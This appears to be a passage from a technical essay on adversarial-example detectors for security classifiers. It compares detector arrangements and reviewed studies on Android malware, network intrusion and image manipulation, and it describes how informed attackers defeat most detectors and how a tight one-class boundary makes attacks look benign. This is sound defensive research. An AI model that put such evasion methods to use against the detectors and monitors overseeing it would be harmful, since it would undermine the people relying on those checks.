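The disagreement rule singles out the second row. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) states the rule formally for Android malware. If the detector's score is below its threshold, the classifier's verdict stands. If the score is above the threshold, an app the classifier calls malicious is treated as malicious, and an app it calls benign is treated as suspicious and needs further action.

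The rule improves on the detector's raw flags by removing the ordinary attacks that the classifier has already caught. The remaining alarms still mix adversarial inputs with missed ordinary attacks and unusual benign inputs, in proportions that depend on the classifier as much as on the detector. Suppose there are 100 ordinary attacks for every adversarial one, and the detector flags the same share of both among the inputs it receives. If the classifier misses 5% of ordinary attacks, the alarms contain five ordinary attacks for each adversarial one, and if it misses 1%, they contain equal numbers. The unusual benign inputs will usually outnumber both kinds of attack.

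The proportions also change over time. When a new family of ordinary attacks appears, the classifier may miss most of them, and the number of disagreements jumps even though nobody has altered any inputs. A software update that changes harmless traffic can have the same effect. A sudden rise in disagreements is therefore a good reason to examine a sample of them, but it isn't enough to conclude that someone is attacking the classifier.

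### In sequence or in parallel

Bunzel and Siwakoti's two arrangements put the detector either behind the classifier or beside it. Both block exactly the same inputs if the defender blocks whatever either model flags.

They therefore have the same false-positive rate. If the classifier flags 0.5% of benign inputs, the detector flags 1%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)(1 - 0.01) = 0.01495,$$

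or 1.495%. The rate is slightly below 1.5% because both models flag the same 0.005% of benign inputs. If their errors aren't independent, it can be anywhere from 1%, when every false alarm by the classifier is also one by the detector, to 1.5%, when they share none.

Running the models in sequence saves computation, since the detector doesn't score inputs that the classifier blocks. Running them in parallel uses more, but records the detector's score for every input. The defender needs those scores to measure how much the two models' detections overlap and to notice if the detector has become redundant. A compromise is to run them in sequence and also send the detector a random sample of the blocked inputs.

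A defender who runs the two models in parallel could also raise an alarm only when both flag an input. If their errors were independent, this would cut the false-positive rate to 0.005%. But it would also make the detector useless against adversarial attacks, because the classifier by definition does not flag them.

The March 2026 design in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* runs its models in sequence. Seven models, including a random forest and a small neural network, each classify a traffic record, and a logistic regression combines their outputs. The record goes on to the autoencoder described earlier only if the combined result is benign.

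The paper measured detection with and without the autoencoder, apparently on unaltered attacks, for classifiers trained on the original data and for classifiers also trained on adversarial attacks. The last column below is the increase in detection divided by the share of attacks that the classifiers missed on their own.

| Dataset | Training data for the classifiers | Detected by the classifiers | Detected with the autoencoder | Share of misses the autoencoder caught |
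|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Original | 72.4% | 77.8% | 20% |
| NSL-KDD | Original and adversarial | 90.3% | 93.0% | 28% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Original | 86.05% | 86.23% | 1.3% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Original and adversarial | 99.78% | 99.97% | 86% |

The autoencoder's threshold was the 95th percentile of validation errors, so we would expect it to flag about 5% of benign traffic. On NSL-KDD it flagged much more than 5% of the missed attacks, so it added information that the classifiers lacked. In the third row it caught only 1.3% of the misses, fewer than flagging 5% of the passed records at random would have caught. In the last row it caught 86% of the misses, but the classifiers had missed only 0.22% of attacks.

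The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, but its other results imply a high one on UNSW-NB15. The full system detected about 99% of unaltered attacks but classified only 77.7% of all unaltered records correctly. Missed attacks account for at most one percentage point of the 22.3% it got wrong, so it must have flagged more than a fifth of benign records. We can't tell how many of those false alarms came from the autoencoder. A classifier alone might have caught the same attacks if it were allowed as many false alarms. Step 5 of the test procedure checks this.

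### One-and-a-half-class systems

A classifier trained on both benign inputs and attacks may pass inputs unlike anything in its training data, which a one-class model would flag. But the one-class model usually draws a worse boundary between benign inputs and ordinary attacks, because it wasn't trained on the attacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) combined the two kinds of model and tested the combination on spam and malware in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*.

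Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, applied the same design to photographs:

1. A two-class model learns from examples of both classes.
2. A one-class model learns from the first class, and another learns from the second.
3. All three score each input in parallel.
4. A final one-class model, trained on the three scores that first-class examples produce, accepts or rejects the combination.

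In security, the first class would be benign inputs and the second would be ordinary attacks. The final model is a more flexible version of the disagreement rule, and it doesn't require choosing a separate threshold for each model. If benign inputs rarely combine a "benign" score from the two-class model with a high anomaly score, the final model will reject that combination.

Barni and colleagues wanted to distinguish unmanipulated camera photographs from ones that someone had resized, smoothed or adjusted for contrast. The manipulated photographs represent ordinary attacks, and manipulated photographs altered again to hide the manipulation represent adversarial ones. Without adversarial attacks, the two-class model separated the classes perfectly. The one-class model of unmanipulated photographs had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, and the combined system reached 0.99 on all three tasks, so combining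 the models reduced accuracy very little.

The combined system also handled harmless changes better than the one-class model. On the resizing task, mild JPEG compression of the test photographs (quality setting 85) cut the one-class model's accuracy to 71%, compared with 90% for the two-class model and 88% for the combined system.

Attacks aimed at the two-class model alone fooled it every time but never fooled the combined system. Attacks aimed at the combined system always succeeded, but they had to make the mean squared change to the photographs' pixels 1.6 to 2.7 times as large, depending on the task.

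Even then, the one-class model of unmanipulated photographs flagged between 77% and 99% of the images that fooled the whole system. The final model had learned to give its output too little weight. Blocking every image that either model flagged would have stopped most of these images, but with more false alarms, and the attacker would have targeted that rule instead.

A one-and-a-half-class system is a good choice for a defender who has ordinary attacks to train on and wants a single, better classifier. It doesn't help a defender who has only benign data, since two of its four models need attacks for training. It also gives a single verdict, so it can't distinguish adversarial attacks from ordinary ones.

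### Responding to a flag

When the classifier passes an input and the detector flags it, the defender can block the input, hold it for a person to check, or run it through another model.

#### Blocking and deferring

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call blocking the conservative mode and setting the input aside the deferred mode. They compared the two on a collection of about 23,000 Android apps, half of them malicious, using a neural network as the base classifier and five detectors:

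- KDE looks for unusual activity in the classifier's last hidden layer.
- DLA examines activity in all the classifier's dense layers.
- DNN+ adds an extra output to the classifier for adversarial inputs.
- ICNN is a separate network that reads the app's features directly.
- PAD-SMA pairs an ICNN detector with a classifier, and trains both on adversarial attacks.

The table shows how much performance each mode loses when nobody is attacking. In deferred mode, the false-positive rate covers only the apps the detector did not set aside.

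| Detector | False-positive rate, conservative | False-positive rate, deferred | Apps set aside, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | | |
| KDE | 5.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| DLA | 4.3% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| DNN+ | 6.2% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| ICNN | 10.6% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Deferring appears to cause far fewer errors, but this is partly because the system makes no decision about the difficult apps, so they aren't counted as errors. Someone still has to decide, and an app store that reviews 100,000 apps a month would need people to check about 5,000 of them.

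With KDE, those people might find little. Blocking the apps it flagged raised the false-positive rate from 3.1% to 5.5%, but the share of malware missed stayed at 2.13%. The identical miss rate suggests that KDE was protecting the same network as the baseline. If so, every app on which the two models disagreed was harmless.

#### The three flag rates

The paper doesn't list separate flag rates for benign apps and ordinary malware, but we can estimate them by comparing the two modes. With KDE, for example, the malware that got past both models was 2.13% of all malware and 2.24% of the malware that KDE didn't flag. KDE therefore left 2.13/2.24, or about 95%, of the malware unflagged and flagged the other 5%. A similar calculation gives the rate for benign apps. Together, the two estimates match the share of apps set aside to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

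The last column below covers attackers who altered malware to fool the classifier without knowing about the detector.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Ordinary malware flagged | Adversarial malware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 2.4% | 5% | 8% |
| DLA | 1.7% | 9% | 6% |
| DNN+ | 4.1% | 6% | 39% |
| ICNN | 7.6% | 2% | 2% |
| PAD-SMA | 2.8% | 6% | 97% |

None of these detectors flags much ordinary malware, so none repeats the classifier's work the way a benign-only model can. The low flag rate is partly due to how the researchers set each threshold. They chose it to flag about 5% of a validation set containing both benign apps and ordinary malware, so both counted as expected inputs.

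But avoiding redundancy didn't make most of the detectors useful. ICNN flagged benign apps more often than adversarial malware, and DLA flagged ordinary malware more often than adversarial malware. PAD-SMA separated the three kinds of app very well, but it was trained on adversarial attacks. The calculation also shows that the deferred mode set aside every flagged app, including malware that the classifier had already caught. The disagreement rule as stated would have sent fewer apps for review, about 1.2% of the total for KDE.

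#### Asking another model

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* that a flag alone doesn't show whether network traffic is harmful. An attacker can alter benign traffic so that it sets off alarms, and send so much of it that analysts stop trusting the system. Treating every altered input as malicious would help that attacker.

Yuan and colleagues use two classifiers. A neural network classifies the traffic first, and a detector checks the activity in the network's hidden layers. If the detector flags the traffic, the system replaces the network's label with one from the second classifier, which labels an input according to the labelled examples around it. They chose this second classifier because alterations designed to fool the neural network fooled the second classifier much less often.

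In the worst case, attacks cut the neural network's accuracy to 17.9%. The whole system's accuracy stayed above 70% under comparable attacks and above 90% on unaltered traffic. The detector was trained on adversarial examples, so these results don't show how well the system would work with a detector trained only on benign data.

A detector trained only on benign data might flag nearly all ordinary attacks. The system would then discard the neural network's correct verdicts on them and rely on the second classifier. Sending on only the inputs where the detector and the network disagree would avoid this, but benign traffic altered to look malicious would stay blocked. A defender has to decide which of these errors matters more.

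A second classifier can greatly reduce false alarms. In the calculation above, blocking every flagged input gave a false-positive rate of 1.495%. If a second classifier wrongly confirmed only 5% of the benign inputs sent to it, the rate would be about 0.55%. But the detector and the second classifier must now both catch an adversarial attack to stop it. If the detector flags 80% of these attacks and the second classifier recognises 80% of those, the system stops 64%. The 5% and 80% assumed for the second classifier may be optimistic, because it receives only unusual inputs, which are probably harder than average.

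#### What an analyst needs to know

Slides from a Stanford course, citing Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), recommend processing an anomaly detector's alerts before anyone reads them and adding information that speeds up inspection. They also advise developers to find out what their system can and can't detect, and why.

A useful alarm would state that the classifier passed the input, list the features that made the input unusual, and show the most similar benign examples. It could also list recent alarms from the same device. An analyst who sees that 300 alarms began just after a software update can deal with them together. An alarm with only the word "adversarial" and a score leaves out this information, and a detector that learned only from benign data has no basis for using that word.

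The number of alarms matters as much as their content. On a network with a million benign windows a day, the 1% detector would disagree with the classifier about 9,950 times. If each check took five minutes, the team would need more than 100 analysts working eight-hour days. A team that can check only 200 a day needs a threshold that flags about 0.02% of benign windows. The detector's usefulness to that team depends on its detection rate at that threshold, which may be far lower than the published rate, as it was for the jailbreak detector MTK.

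The effect of deferring also depends on the system. An app store can hold an app until someone has checked it. But many intrusion detectors receive only a copy of the traffic, as Yuan and colleagues describe, so the original may arrive before anyone reads the alarm.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector has to fool only the classifier, while an informed attacker looks for inputs that fool both models. Fooling both is harder, but most published detectors haven't made it hard enough to stop an informed attacker.

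The Android detectors did much worse once the attacker took them into account. Attacks succeeded every time against KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN. PAD-SMA, which had stopped 97% of attacks by uninformed attackers, stopped only about 5% when the attacker could make any number of changes. In these tests, the attacker altered the recorded features of apps and had full knowledge of both models, so the results describe a worst case.

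They also allow a rough version of step 5. AT-MaxMA is a classifier trained on adversarial attacks, with no detector, and its false-positive rate of 9.6% is close to the 10.4% of PAD-SMA in conservative mode. Against informed attackers, AT-MaxMA stopped more attacks than PAD-SMA when changes were limited and slightly fewer when they were unlimited. For this threat, I would choose AT-MaxMA over PAD-SMA because it is simpler to run and no less secure overall.

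#### A tighter boundary moves the attacks

A benign-only detector also affects what successful attacks look like. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with inputs described by $N$ yes-or-no features, where the one benign example has "yes" for every feature. A one-class model that accepts only this pattern lets through one random attempt in $2^N$, or one in 1,024 with ten features. A classifier that checks a single feature lets through half. But any attack that gets past the one-class model is identical to the benign example, while nearly all those that get past the simple classifier still differ from it in some other feature.

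They found the same pattern when the attacker could only submit inputs and see whether the system accepted them. On artificial data with ten features, a one-class model accepted 4% of attacks and a two-class model accepted 99%. On recordings of mouse movements, used to tell people from bots, the models accepted 88% and 99%. To see how closely the attacks resembled benign data, they used a separate one-class model trained on benign examples. On the artificial data, it mistook 67% of attacks on the one-class model for benign inputs, and 10% of those on the two-class model. On the mouse data, the rates were 23% and 1%.

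This can also remove the disagreements that a defender would use to notice the attack. Sethi and colleagues trained 50 classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and measured the share of successful attacks on which they were clearly divided. For attacks on the two-class model, the share was 28% on the ten-feature data and 14% on the mouse data. For attacks on the one-class model, it was zero on both datasets.

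The damage can continue after the attack. If the defender later discovers these attacks and tries to retrain, the two classes overlap, and the existing features may no longer separate the two. If the defender misses them and refits the detector to recent traffic, the attacks become part of the reference data.

I think this argument is weaker for real attacks than the figures suggest, because the attacker in these experiments only needed the system to accept an input, not to do any harm with it. A real attack that has to look benign may become slower or less effective. Someone who can try 100 passwords a second gets through 10,000 in under two minutes. If they have to slow down to one a minute to avoid detection, the same list takes about a week, so the detector protects many accounts even though it never flags the attack.

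Sethi and colleagues suggest keeping later attacks detectable by hiding the importance of some features from the attacker. An attacker who learns only from the classifier's responses has no reason to make the hidden features look normal. This favours a second-opinion detector that uses different features from the classifier and whose verdicts the attacker can't see. If the system blocks an input immediately, the attacker learns that something went wrong. Deferring with a silent alarm avoids this, an advantage that the false-positive rates don't measure.

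### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr's theorem helps explain why informed attackers defeat so many detectors. It shows that a detector robust to input changes of size up to $\epsilon$ can be converted into a slow classifier that is robust to changes of size up to $\epsilon/2$, with no higher failure rate.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct about half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ turns a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

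Both constructions need searches that are impractical for large neural networks, but they show that detection doesn't avoid the difficulty of robust classification. The claims for 12 of the 14 image detectors Tramèr examined implied classifiers far better than any known. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On one set of photographs, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier and 37% for a detector facing changes twice as large.

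The link between detection and classification is even closer in security if attackers alter only malicious inputs. The defender can then use the conservative mode, which treats every rejection as "malicious". Any altered attack that the system rejects gets the correct label, so the system is a classifier robust at the full distance $\epsilon$, with no search needed. A claim that such a detector stops 97% of adversarial attacks is therefore also a claim about a classifier, and readers should compare it with the best robust classifiers for the same task. PAD-SMA's 97% would have been extraordinary by that standard, but it didn't hold against an informed attacker.

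Tramèr's theorem addresses a different problem from the missing attack data. It concerns the worst alteration an attacker could find, and it applies even if the defender has unlimited examples of every class. The exchange argument, which applies even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, concerns what a defender can learn from benign examples about two kinds of attack.

A system can solve either problem without solving the other. A computer that runs only programs on an approved list is robust, because no altered malware gets through, but it rejects ordinary malware in the same way and so can't tell the two apart. In the earlier example with one number per input, the rule with two centres can tell altered attacks from ordinary ones because it has examples of ordinary attacks. But an informed attacker can defeat it by moving the input a little closer to the benign centre, and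 more examples of ordinary attacks wouldn't prevent that.
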